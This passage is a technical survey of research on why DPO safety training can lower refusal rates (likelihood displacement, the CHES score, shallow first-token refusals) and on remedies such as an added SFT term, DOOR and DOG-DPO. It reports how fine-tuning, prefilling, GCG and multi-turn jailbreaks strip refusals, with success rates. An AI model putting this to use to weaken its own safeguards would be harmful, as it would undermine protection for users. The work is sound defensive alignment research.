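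Razin and colleagues checked one part of the explanation against real models. They split $d$ into a part along $W_{y^+}$ and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part comes from subtracting $W_{y^-}$, and tokens that align with it can be unrelated to the preferred answer or opposite to it. In the three-token example, the parallel part has length 0.89 and the perpendicular part 2.68. In the real models, the perpendicular part was longer for all six pairs. For Gemma-2B with "No" preferred over "Never", it was 3.14 against 0.16. But it was also longer for the three pairs that preferred "Yes" over "No", where no token with the opposite meaning gained probability. The measurement fits the theory, but a developer cannot use it to predict when displacement will turn catastrophic.

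Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers, training on a pair for one prompt can also lower the preferred token's probability on another prompt. This can happen when the same token is preferred on one prompt and dispreferred on the other. They also found that the hidden vectors of their Persona prompts always had positive dot products with one another, so an update that pushes a token up or down on one prompt pushes it the same way on the others. Datasets of refusals probably contain many such conflicts, because a stock phrase such as "I cannot" can be in the preferred response to one request and the dispreferred response to another.

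### From single tokens to whole refusals

The mathematical result is much weaker for longer responses, where each position has its own hidden vector. Razin and colleagues derive the rate of change in probability for any response whose first token differs from those of both responses in the pair. One term is the same as in the one-token case, applied to the first tokens. The others depend on how similar the hidden vectors of the three responses are, and each similarity can raise or lower the probability, depending on the model's current predictions.

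For the preferred response, they found that the direction of these pushes is mostly known, which led to the CHES score, a measure of the similarity between two responses (covered in the next section). For any other response, they could not say in general which way the pushes go. No theorem therefore shows that compliance becomes more likely when the preferred and dispreferred responses are both refusals. That claim rests on the refusal rates they measured and on evidence about how chat models refuse.

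The choice to refuse seems to be concentrated in a response's first few tokens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a 7-billion-parameter Gemma chat model began 96.7 per cent of its answers with "I am unable".

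They then forced the pretrained versions of these models, which had no safety training, to begin each answer with a refusal phrase. The models wrote the rest, and GPT-4 judged whether the answer was harmful.

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B, harmful answers | Gemma-7B, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

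Pretraining had evidently taught these models how to finish a refusal, so safety training only had to make them start one. Conversely, when Qi and colleagues forced the chat models to begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50 per cent as the forced opening got longer. They also compared the next-token predictions of chat and pretrained models along harmful answers, and found that the predictions differed by far the most at the first few tokens.

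If a model's refusals depend so heavily on their openings, a small shift there can greatly change its behaviour. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two updates and 87.9 per cent after six. The model's predictions changed most at the opening tokens. This data taught compliance directly, unlike the pairs of two refusals in the DPO experiment, but the result shows that a few updates can be enough to remove most refusals.

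A rough calculation shows that the shift from refusing to complying in the DPO experiment was small compared with the total displacement. The probability of a particular refusal is the probability of refusing at all, times the probability of that wording given that the model refuses. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, the log-probability of refusing fell by $\ln(0.744/0.334) \approx 0.8$, while the log-probability of its preferred responses fell by 48.1 on average. If all prompts behaved like the average one, and all the preferred responses were refusals, about 47 of those 48 units would reflect movement from one wording of a refusal to another, which is benign, and less than one unit would account for all the lost refusals. For Gemma-2B-IT, the log-probability of refusing fell by 0.4 and that of the preferred responses by 59.2. Neither condition holds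 exactly, but the gap is wide enough to explain why the size of the displacement is such a poor predictor of how many refusals a model will lose.

### Why the opening is exposed

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why safety training acts mostly on the first tokens. Lyu and colleagues observe that a pretrained model continues a response consistently with how it began. They prove that if the model already gives the next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the gradient at that position is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant that limits how strongly the scores depend on the weights. Training can therefore barely change the prediction there. Since late tokens in a refusal are predictable, SFT and DPO both learn mainly from the early ones.

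The proof assumes that the late tokens are almost certain, but Lyu and colleagues found that they are not in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured both models' predictions on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is just $C$, which rules nothing out. Lyu and colleagues therefore present the measurement as support for a softer version of their assumption.

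Their DPO analysis also assumes that a refusal competes with a harmful answer. When two refusals compete, any opening they share cancels out of the loss, because the margin subtracts one response's log-probability from the other's. The loss therefore has no term for how likely the model is to begin that way. Gemma-2B-IT's two refusals to the terrorism prompt both began "I cannot provide", and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's two refusals to the pyramid scheme prompt both began with "I". After training, Gemma's answer began with a title and Llama's with an email subject line, so both models departed from their old refusals at the first token, which was part of the shared opening.

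This limits how far the three-token example applies. In Razin and colleagues' idealised model, a preference pair whose responses share a first token does not move the hidden vector at the first position. The probability of starting to refuse can then change only as a side effect of changes to the unembedding vectors and, in a real network, to the layers that every position shares. The loss does not counteract such a change, because lowering the probability of a shared opening does not increase the loss.

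A DPO update on one pair can also change the probability of similar responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a test in which a single DPO step on one pair raised the likelihood of the preferred response and of a hand-edited paraphrase of it, while unrelated responses hardly changed. The paper suggests this spillover as a possible cause of displacement. By the same logic, training against one refusal should also lower the probability of similar refusals, including the preferred one and the opening they share. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the test covered only increases in likelihood and did not involve refusals.

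Later work also suggests that standard DPO safety training has some effect well beyond the first few tokens of a response, though a weaker one than a version that trains in stages. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly each method suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 on the paper's scale for standard DPO and 9.0 for the staged version.

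*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined chat models partway through an answer by inserting the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and reading the hidden vectors at those tokens. The vectors separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation became clearer as the answer went on. A model that has begun to comply may therefore still have the information it would need to stop. The experiment did not test whether this remains true after DPO has lowered a model's refusal rate.

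The most direct test of the first-token account would be to measure the probability of a refusing first token on each unsafe prompt before and after DPO. If the account is right, that probability should fall on the prompts where the model stopped refusing, even when both responses in the training pair opened with the same words. Razin and colleagues published the average change for whole responses but not for opening tokens, so the link between the one-token theory and the lost refusals remains an inference.

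## Which preference pairs cause the loss

Razin and colleagues had to extend their one-token analysis to whole responses to find the harmful pairs in a real dataset. The result, Theorem 3, led to a score that anyone with access to a model's weights can compute for any preference pair before training. On the safety data, the score ranked pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers as riskier than pairs with one of each.

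### How one response drags down another

Razin and colleagues keep the idealised model from the one-token case, in which training directly moves the unembedding vectors and one hidden vector for each position in a response. If the two responses already differ at the first token, they share only the hidden vector at that position, and moving it has the same effects as in the one-token case. Moving the preferred response's later hidden vectors can only raise that response's probability.

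All positions share the same unembedding vectors. When training makes a token less likely at some position in the dispreferred response, it changes that token's unembedding vector. This change also lowers the token's logit at every position in the preferred response where the hidden vector points in a similar direction. Changes to the unembedding vectors alone can therefore lower the probability of a longer preferred response, though they can never do so when the answers are one token long.

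Theorem 3 adds up this carry-over. Let $h^+_k$ be the hidden vector from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred response, and $h^-_{k'}$ the same for the dispreferred response. The carry-over contributes the following to the rate of change of the preferred response's log-probability:

$$-\sum_{k,k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'}\, \big(h^+_k \cdot h^-_{k'}\big) \;+\; \sum_{k,k'} \alpha^+_{k,k'}\, \big(h^+_k \cdot h^+_{k'}\big)$$

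The first sum compares every position in the preferred response with every position in the dispreferred one. The second compares the preferred response's positions with one another. If the coefficients $\alpha$ are positive, the preferred response tends to lose probability when its hidden vectors resemble those of the dispreferred response more than they resemble each other.

Each coefficient is the dot product of the model's prediction errors at two positions and lies between -2 and 2. The prediction error is a list with one entry per vocabulary token. The entry is one minus the token's probability for the token that comes next, and the negative of the token's probability for every other token. The coefficient is positive when the two errors are alike, such as when the model gave the same common word a high probability at both positions but a different word came next.

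*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) reaches a similar condition without the idealised model. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to all of the network's weights. After a small DPO step, the preferred response's log-probability changes by approximately

$$C\,\big(\lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-\big)$$

where $C$ is positive. The preferred response therefore loses probability when the two gradients overlap by more than the squared length of its own. Theorem 3's two sums are this same expression restricted to the unembedding vectors.

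### The CHES score

The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is what remains of the two sums when every coefficient is set to one, with the sign reversed so that a higher score means more risk. Let $S^+$ be the sum of the preferred response's hidden vectors and $S^-$ the sum of the dispreferred response's. Then

$$\text{CHES} = S^+ \cdot S^- - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2 = S^+ \cdot (S^- - S^+)$$

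If both responses begin with the same words, the hidden vectors for that shared opening cancel in the bracket of the second form. Computing the score takes one pass of the data through the model and no gradients. The hidden vectors depend on the model, so the same pair can score high for one model and low for another.

Setting the coefficients to one is a rough approximation. Razin and colleagues estimated them for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on two public preference datasets, and on average just over 69 per cent were positive. For the rest, more similar hidden vectors move the preferred response's probability in the opposite direction to the one the score assumes. The researchers acknowledge that the negative share is not negligible, but defend the simplification on the grounds that the score predicts displacement well.

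The approximation also ignores the size of the coefficients. If the model gives the next token a probability of 0.99, every coefficient involving that position is at most 0.02 in size, but the score treats it as 1. Refusals often end in stock phrases, such as an offer to help with something else, and a chat model probably gives much of this text a high probability. These words can make up a large part of a refusal's score even though they have little effect on training.

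### Testing the score on general preference data

Razin and colleagues tested the score on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, two public preference datasets that mostly concern ordinary requests. They took 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback and the 9,691 pairs in AlpacaFarm's human-preference set, then dropped pairs with empty text or very long prompts. They scored every remaining pair with each of the three models.

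The researchers took five subsets of 512 pairs from each ranking, at the lowest scores, the highest scores, and around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset with DPO for one epoch, about 16 updates, and measured the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses. They ran each test three times.

On UltraFeedback, ranking the five subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much log-probability their preferred responses lost, for all three models. Preferred responses in the lowest-scoring subsets gained log-probability. A random ranking would match for any one model once in 120 tries. The researchers report similar results on AlpacaFarm and with the IPO loss.

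They compared the score with two other measures of similarity, and neither predicted displacement. One was edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. Pal and colleagues suggested in 2024 that pairs with a small edit distance cause displacement. The other was the dot product of the two responses' final hidden vectors. In almost every subset chosen with these measures, the preferred responses became more likely, and the few decreases were small.

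Edit distance can miss similarity in meaning. Gemma-2B-IT's two refusals to the terrorism prompt mean nearly the same thing, but they are far apart by edit distance because they share little wording after their opening. The final-vector measure covers only one position in each response and does not subtract the squared length of the preferred response's vector. Two identical responses can therefore get any positive value on it, depending on how long their vectors are, whereas their CHES score is always zero.

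### Why raw scores track length

In the pairs with the highest scores, the dispreferred response was often the longer one. For Gemma-2B, one of these pairs had a prompt asking for a tutorial on a messy fishtail braid, with a preferred response of 268 tokens and a dispreferred response of 564. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred response was often the longer one. For Llama-3-8B, one of these pairs had a 508-token recipe for crab bisque as the preferred response and a 16-token dispreferred response consisting of a title and a confidence rating.

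This happens because almost all hidden vectors point in broadly similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99 per cent of the dot products between hidden vectors from different responses were positive. *ECHO* (2026), a paper on vocabulary collapse in preference training, cites several earlier findings that hidden vectors share a common average, which would produce this pattern.

Suppose every dot product equals the same positive number $c$, and the preferred and dispreferred responses have $T^+$ and $T^-$ tokens. The score is then $c\,T^+(T^- - T^+)$, which is positive whenever the dispreferred response is longer. The braid pair would score about $79{,}000c$ and the bisque pair about $-250{,}000c$, regardless of the responses' content.

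Length may be a real cause of displacement, since a longer dispreferred response gives training more positions at which to lower token probabilities. The researchers did not compare the score with the simple difference in length, so their tests on general preference data do not show how much of the score's accuracy came from measuring similarity.

### The length-normalized score

For the safety data, Razin and colleagues divided each sum of hidden vectors by the number of tokens. With $m^+$ and $m^-$ as the two responses' mean hidden vectors, the length-normalized score is

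$$\overline{\text{CHES}} = m^+ \cdot m^- - \lVert m^+ \rVert^2$$

An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows why this matters for refusals, which are usually much shorter than compliant answers. The preferred response is a 40-token refusal with mean hidden vector $(3, 1)$, whose squared norm is 10. The table lists its scores against three possible dispreferred responses.

| Dispreferred response | Mean hidden vector | Tokens | Length-normalized score | Raw score |
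|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second refusal | (3.5, 1) | 40 | +1.5 | +2,400 |
| Compliance, unrelated direction | (-1, 3) | 400 | -10 | -16,000 |
| Compliance, overlapping direction | (2, 2) | 400 | -2 | +112,000 |

The second refusal has a dot product of $3 \times 3.5 + 1 \times 1 = 11.5$ with the preferred one, so its normalized score is $11.5 - 10 = 1.5$. The first compliant answer has a dot product of $-3 + 3 = 0$, so its normalized score is $-10$. The normalized score ranks both mixed pairs as safer than the two-refusal pair.

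The raw score ranks the pair in the last row as by far the riskiest only because the compliant answer is ten times as long. Many real mixed pairs may resemble the last row, since real hidden vectors nearly always have positive dot products. Filtering out pairs with high raw scores could then remove the pairs that train a model to refuse.

The score also depends on which response has the preferred label. If the second refusal were preferred, its squared length of 13.25 would replace 10, and the pair would score $11.5 - 13.25 = -1.75$. In general, a pair's scores in the two orders add up to minus the squared distance between the mean vectors:

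$$\overline{\text{CHES}}(a,b) + \overline{\text{CHES}}(b,a) = -\lVert m_a - m_b \rVert^2$$

If a developer picks the preferred response at random from two refusals, the expected score is half of this sum, or $-0.125$ in the example, compared with $-10$ for the mixed pair with the vector $(-1, 3)$. The expected score is therefore close to zero for responses with similar hidden vectors and far below zero for responses with very different ones.

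The researchers use the score only to rank pairs within a dataset. A score of zero does not mark the point where displacement begins, because the score leaves out the first-token terms and the gains from moving the hidden vectors.

### Same-type pairs and mixed pairs in the safety data

Razin and colleagues ranked the SORRY-Bench training pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by the normalized score. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. The score uses no refusal labels, so the hidden vectors must have reflected the difference between refusing and complying.

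The ranking alone doesn't show that the same-type pairs caused the loss of refusals, so the researchers trained both chat models on only the two-refusal pairs and, separately, on only the two-compliance pairs. In both cases the preferred responses lost probability and the refusal rate dropped, as it had with the full dataset. They published no refusal rates for these runs, so it's unclear which type lowered the rate more or whether either type alone accounts for the whole drop.

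These runs were also small, especially those on two-compliance pairs. A rough estimate from the published refusal rates is that Llama's dataset contained 78 to 95 such pairs, or about three batches of 32. If the researchers trained for one epoch again, the loss of refusals came after about three updates. Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on openly harmful answers can remove refusals that quickly, but they used SFT rather than DPO.

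Training on the lowest-scoring 5 per cent of the original pairs prevented the drop in refusal rates but not displacement. The log-probability of the preferred responses still fell by 45.7 in Gemma-2B-IT and 27.7 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is 23 and 42 per cent less than on the full dataset. The lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals, or at least not to compliance. Filtering therefore probably worked more by selecting pairs that distinguish refusing from complying than by keeping the preferred responses likely.

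A developer could select such pairs more simply by keeping those in which a judge labels one response a refusal and the other compliance. The researchers report runs on each of the two same-type sets but none on the mixed pairs alone, so it is unclear whether the score adds anything to the labels that the safety pipeline already produces. The score could help if some mixed pairs are riskier than others, or if the judge's labels are poor.

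The score cannot replace the labels, however. In the invented example, the mixed pair with the vector $(-1, 3)$ scores $-10$ whichever response is preferred, because its two vectors have the same length and a dot product of zero. A filter based only on the score would keep such a pair even if a labelling error marked the harmful answer as preferred.

### Does displacement explain the two-compliance case?

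Displacement plausibly explains the loss of refusals for two-refusal pairs, but not for two-compliance pairs. In a two-compliance pair, the preferred response already gives harmful help. If it loses probability to other harmful answers, the displacement is benign by Razin and colleagues' definition. If it loses probability to refusals, the model becomes safer.

The one-token experiments also don't suggest that pairs of two compliant responses cause a loss of refusals. The closest equivalent is training the model to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", which made the opposite-meaning tokens "No", "Never" and "Maybe" more likely, and this would correspond to more refusals.

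Ordinary learning could also explain the loss of refusals, because the training rewards a harmful answer. The models did not simply learn to produce the preferred answers, which became less likely on average, but they might have learned to begin answers in a compliant way. The log-probability of a whole response can fall even if the log-probability of its opening rises.

The losses may also have occurred on other prompts. When a prompt drew two compliant answers, the model usually seldom refused it to begin with, so its refusal rate had little room to fall. If the researchers measured refusal rates on the whole training set, which they do not specify, most of the drop would have to come from prompts absent from these runs. In that case, updates on some prompts could have changed the model's answers to others, or refusals could be generally fragile under further training.

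Razin and colleagues conclude that both types of pair are responsible for the drop, but do not show which responses gained probability in the two-compliance runs. Measuring the probability of a refusing first token on prompts inside and outside the training subset would help distinguish between the explanations. A second run with the labels swapped would also help, because if the drop persists, it cannot come from rewarding one particular harmful answer.

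### Effects between pairs and later ways of choosing them

The score rates each pair separately, but *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* reports that when training combines many pairs, the gradient from one also affects similar responses in other pairs. Two pairs with low scores could therefore still interfere with each other.

Training also changes the hidden vectors from which the score is computed. *ECHO* describes a shared offset in hidden states that grows during preference training until the model's output collapses. That is a much more extreme failure than a lost refusal, but if milder shifts occur in safety training, scores from the starting model will become less accurate as training goes on. A developer who trains in several rounds would then need to recompute the scores for each round.

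*DPO-Shift* also attributes displacement to the similarity of the two responses in a pair, but its remedy changes the loss rather than the data. *DOG-DPO* (2026) selects safety pairs with a geometry-based procedure and reports that DPO stays stable on the smaller set, which supports careful selection in general. Neither paper tests the CHES score on safety data.

Some developers choose pairs by how much safer one response is than the other. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) scores each response for risk and keeps a pair only if the difference in scores exceeds a threshold and the preferred response is itself safe enough. Its stated reason is that pairs without a clear difference, or with an unsafe preferred response, give weak or misleading signals that can destabilize training. The threshold would remove most two-refusal pairs, and the safety requirement would remove two-compliance pairs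 as well as mixed pairs with the wrong label.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a looser rule for a family of Japanese language models. The developers sampled four responses to each safety prompt, and a judge model rated each from 1 to 5 for safety. They required the best response to score above 3 and at least one point higher than the worst. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

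This rule excludes pairs with two clearly harmful answers, but two refusals rated 5 and 4 would pass. The length limit could also discard many mixed pairs, since a one-sentence refusal and a full harmful answer rarely have similar lengths. If the models usually refuse briefly, the filtered data could contain a larger share of two-refusal pairs than the original data.

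## Changes to the data or the loss that prevented it

Razin and colleagues tried three remedies on the same two chat models. They trained on a small part of the original pairs chosen by CHES score, on all the original pairs with an SFT term added to the loss, and on gold pairs instead of the models' own responses. All three prevented the drop in refusal rates, and filtering by CHES score raised refusals more than the SFT term did.

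### How the researchers tuned each remedy

For the filter, they ranked the pairs by the length-normalized score, which is high when the model represents the two responses similarly, and kept the 5 per cent with the lowest scores, about 18 of the 370 pairs. They reused the learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ from training on the full dataset, so the cut-off was the only new setting. Keeping up to 15 per cent (about 55 pairs) gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

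A limit of that size is consistent with the number of mixed pairs. Llama's dataset probably contained at most 33 and Gemma's at most 78, so larger subsets have to include more pairs whose two responses are the same type. The 55 Llama pairs probably already included some of these, without visible harm.

Filtering also shortens training. One pass over 18 pairs in batches of 32 takes a single weight update, compared with about 12 for the full dataset. That update can be large, because RMSProp's running average starts at zero. With PyTorch's default settings, the first step moves each weight by about ten times the learning rate, and the twelfth by about three times. Less training might explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they rose. Razin and colleagues report no run on 18 randomly chosen pairs, which would separate the effect of choosing good pairs from that of training less.

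The SFT term rewards the model directly for giving the preferred response a high probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} - \lambda \log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$$

The researchers kept the learning rate at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and tried 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for $\lambda$, with three runs of each. They chose the value with the highest average refusal rate on the training set, which was 0.1 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1 for Gemma-2B-IT.

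Their analysis shows why the term works. It adds a second part to the earlier formula for the gradients $g^+$ and $g^-$, so the preferred response's log-probability changes at the rate

$$C\,\big(\lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-\big) + \lambda \lVert g^+ \rVert^2$$

The two gradients can now overlap $1 + \lambda/C$ times as much before the preferred response loses probability. At the start of training $C$ equals $\beta/2$, or 0.05 here, so this threshold is 1.2 times as high for $\lambda = 0.01$, 3 times for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 21 times for $\lambda = 1$. Losses that give the preferred response more weight than the dispreferred one, such as DPO-Positive, add a similar term.

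The filter raised refusals more than the SFT term did, even though the researchers chose $\lambda$ by refusal rate, which gave the SFT term an advantage. However, Gemma's best $\lambda$ was the largest they tried, so a larger one might have done better. The original data also limits the SFT term, which trains the model to produce the harmful preferred answers in pairs where both answers comply. The filter would have removed most of those pairs.

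For the gold pairs, the researchers used responses that SORRY-Bench's human raters had labelled. For each prompt, they randomly picked one refusal as the preferred response and one compliant answer as the dispreferred one. The responses came from a varied set of models, some with safety training and some without. Every gold pair is therefore a mixed pair with a reliable label, but none is on-policy.

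They tuned the learning rate separately for this dataset, again taking the largest stable value, which was $10^{-6}$. This is a fifth of the rate for the original pairs, so the gold runs differ from the untreated ones in both the data and the size of the updates. Some of the benefit may come from the smaller updates.

### Refusals rose while preferred responses lost probability

The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses after each kind of training.

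| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO on all pairs | -59.2 | -48.1 | Fell sharply |
| SFT term on all pairs | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| Gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |
| Filtered pairs | -45.7 | -27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

The SFT term and the gold pairs stopped likelihood displacement. The filter did not, but it raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. For Gemma, the preferred responses lost nearly as much log-probability with the filter as without it, yet the refusal rate rose with the filter and fell without it.

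The two results are compatible because, as with plain DPO, most of the probability moves between different wordings of a refusal. Even if Llama had refused every time after filtered training, the log-probability of refusing would have risen by only $\ln(1/0.744) \approx 0.3$, while the log-probability of its preferred responses fell by 27.7.

The preferred responses can therefore lose probability without the model refusing less, if that probability goes to other refusals. Where it goes seems to depend on how the two responses in a pair differ. When one refuses and the other complies, an update that separates them moves the model towards refusing in general, much as preferring "No" over "Yes" raised the probability of both denials in the three-token example. When both refuse, the difference between them does not push the model towards refusal.

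The remedies cannot be ranked by the size of their gains either. Other models wrote the gold refusals, so Gemma and Llama probably gave them lower initial probabilities than they gave their own responses, which left more room for an increase.

### Replacing the loss with two separate objectives

Adding an SFT term to DPO's loss keeps the comparison between two responses. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) removed that comparison in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, with a method they call DOOR (dual-objective optimization for refusal).

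They begin with DPO's gradient, treating each response as a single token and assuming that the preferred response refuses and the dispreferred one is harmful. Let $r(y)$ be the model's probability of $y$ divided by the reference model's. A DPO update pushes the refusal's logit up and the harmful answer's logit down, both with the weight

$$w = \frac{r(y^-)^\beta}{r(y^+)^\beta + r(y^-)^\beta} = \sigma\big(-\beta\,(M - M_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

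DPO weights the gradient from each training pair by a factor that starts at one half and shrinks as the margin grows, where the margin is the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the harmful answer. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, the weight is below 0.007 once the margin has grown by 10. It shrinks by the same amount whether the margin grew because the refusal became more likely or because the harmful answer became less likely. DPO can therefore nearly stop reinforcing a refusal that is still improbable.

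Zhao and colleagues also say that DPO suppresses harmful answers disproportionately. Their derivation doesn't support this, because DPO gives equal weight to raising the refusal's log-probability and lowering the harmful answer's throughout training. The derivation does support the claim that learning to refuse stops too early.

They also object that DPO has no term for responses outside the preference pair. If an update that favours the refusal also raises the logit of some unrelated response, the refusal's probability can fall. This describes likelihood displacement in terms of gradients, and they present it as a possibility without proving when it happens.

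DOOR trains on the two responses separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log \pi(y^+ \mid x, y^-_{<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

The first term is SFT on the refusal, but the researchers put a random number of opening tokens from the harmful answer in front of it. The number varies by example. This is meant to teach the model to refuse even after it has begun to comply, and it targets the vulnerability to forced openings that Qi and colleagues found.

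The second term is negative preference optimization (NPO), an existing method for making a model unlearn text. It lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the reference model, and its gradient shrinks as that probability falls. Gradient ascent, which trains against harmful answers without this limit, badly damaged the models' general abilities in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

DOOR's gradient pushes up the refusal's logit with a constant weight of 1, however unlikely the harmful answer has become. It also lowers the logits of all responses in proportion to their probability, including those outside the pair. As in ordinary SFT, learning to refuse slows down only when the refusal is nearly certain.

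In the invented example, DPO's loss was the same for outcomes A and B, although the preferred response lost probability in A and gained it in B. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no harmful opening, DOOR's loss is 33.9 at the start, 31.0 for A and 16.3 for B, so it clearly favours B. But the loss for A is still slightly lower than at the start, so DOOR's loss can also fall while a refusal becomes less likely.

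A weighted version, W-DOOR, emphasizes the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". Each refusal token's weight is the fifth root of the ratio of its probability under a safety-tuned model to its probability under the reference model, so a token that is 32 times more likely under the tuned model gets a weight of 2. The tuned model is trained with DPO, although the paper that proposes W-DOOR criticizes DPO.

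### What the dual-objective loss achieved

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT on 400 unsafe prompts, 180 from SORRY-Bench and 220 from HEx-PHI. The original model wrote the refusals, and a copy fine-tuned on 110 harmful examples wrote the harmful answers. The researchers checked by hand that every pair contained one refusal and one harmful answer. To preserve helpfulness, they also trained on 400 ordinary instructions, which received 80 per cent of the weight in the total loss.

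The main measure was attack success, the share of attempts in which a judge model classified the response as harmful. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues. GCG adds an automatically optimized string to the prompt. In the multi-turn attack, the attacker leads up to the harmful request gradually over a conversation.

| Training | Llama, prefilling | Llama, GCG | Llama, multi-turn | Gemma, prefilling | Gemma, GCG | Gemma, multi-turn |
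|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 34.6% | 19.0% | 55.4% |
| SFT with harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 1.0% | 15.6% | 50.5% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 6.0% | 14.8% | 44.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 0.9% | 10.6% | 52.5% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 34.7% |

DOOR resisted prefilling and GCG attacks better than DPO on both models. Most of its gain on prefilling came from SFT with harmful openings, which alone cut attack success on Llama from 54.7 to 7.1 per cent. The unlearning term helped more clearly against GCG.

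The multi-turn results are much weaker. The test had 94 conversations for Llama and 68 for Gemma, so a single rate has a standard error of 5 to 6 points. DOOR's advantage over DPO on Llama was three conversations, and on Gemma DOOR did worse than DPO. Only W-DOOR on Gemma stands out, with a drop of about 21 points from the untrained model.

The researchers optimized the GCG attacks against the original models and reused them on the trained ones, so an attacker who optimized against the trained model would probably succeed more often. On Llama, they also tested representation rerouting, which trains a model's internal representations instead of comparing answers. The resulting model let through 33.8 per cent of the prefilling attacks, but only 4.5 per cent of the GCG attacks and 21.3 per cent of the multi-turn ones. The last two rates were well below W-DOOR's.

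These experiments do not show whether DOOR would have prevented the loss of refusals in Razin and colleagues' models. Zhao and colleagues report no refusal rates on plain unsafe prompts, and their data contained no pairs of two refusals. They found that DPO made the preferred refusals less likely after a harmful opening than in the original model. Yet here too the model became harder to attack, since prefilling attacks on Llama succeeded less than half as often after DPO.

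### Selecting pairs by the direction between two responses

*DOG-DPO* leaves the loss alone and selects a small part of a large safety dataset before training. Its purpose is to save computation, but its starting point is close to that of the CHES score. For each pair, the method subtracts the dispreferred response's mean hidden vector from the preferred one's:

$$z = m^+ - m^-$$

The length-normalized CHES score is the negative dot product of this difference, $z$, with $m^+$ ($-m^+ \cdot z$). The CHES filter scores each pair with this single number and keeps the pairs with the lowest scores. *DOG-DPO* keeps the direction of $z$ and tries to select a set of pairs that covers as wide a range of directions as possible.

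The method first finds the 50 main directions along which $z$ varies in the largest dataset, then adds directions from each smaller dataset that the largest one misses. For each pair, it squares the components along these directions and gives less weight to unusual values in the added directions. The norm of the resulting vector, $q$, measures the strength of the pair's signal. Two nearly identical refusals have a difference vector close to zero, so their $q$ is also close to zero.

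Finally, the method builds the subset one pair at a time, favouring pairs that increase the determinant of a matrix of similarities. For two pairs with strengths $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $K$ between 0 and 1, the determinant is

$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\, (1 - K^2)$$

If the strengths stay the same, two pairs with a similarity of 0.1 give a determinant about 50 times larger than two pairs with a similarity of 0.99. A near-duplicate therefore adds little, even if it is a strong example on its own.

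Squaring the components discards their sign, so swapping the preferred and dispreferred labels would not change a pair's values along the main directions. Like the CHES filter, the method needs correct labels, because it cannot reliably reject a pair that rewards the harmful answer.

The experiments used five public safety datasets with 259,000 pairs in total. The table gives robustness (100 per cent minus the attack success rate), averaged over four attack benchmarks.

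| Training pairs | Gemma-3-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 74.6% |
| 30,000 at random | 69.2% | 81.1% |
| 30,000 chosen with a reward model | 71.7% | 96.0% |
| 30,000 chosen by *DOG-DPO* | 77.3% | 96.6% |
| All 259,000 | 74.4% | 97.7% |

With 11.6 per cent of the pairs, the method beat full-data training on Gemma and came within about a point of it on Llama. It did much better than random selection on both models, but on Llama, selecting pairs with a reward model worked nearly as well.

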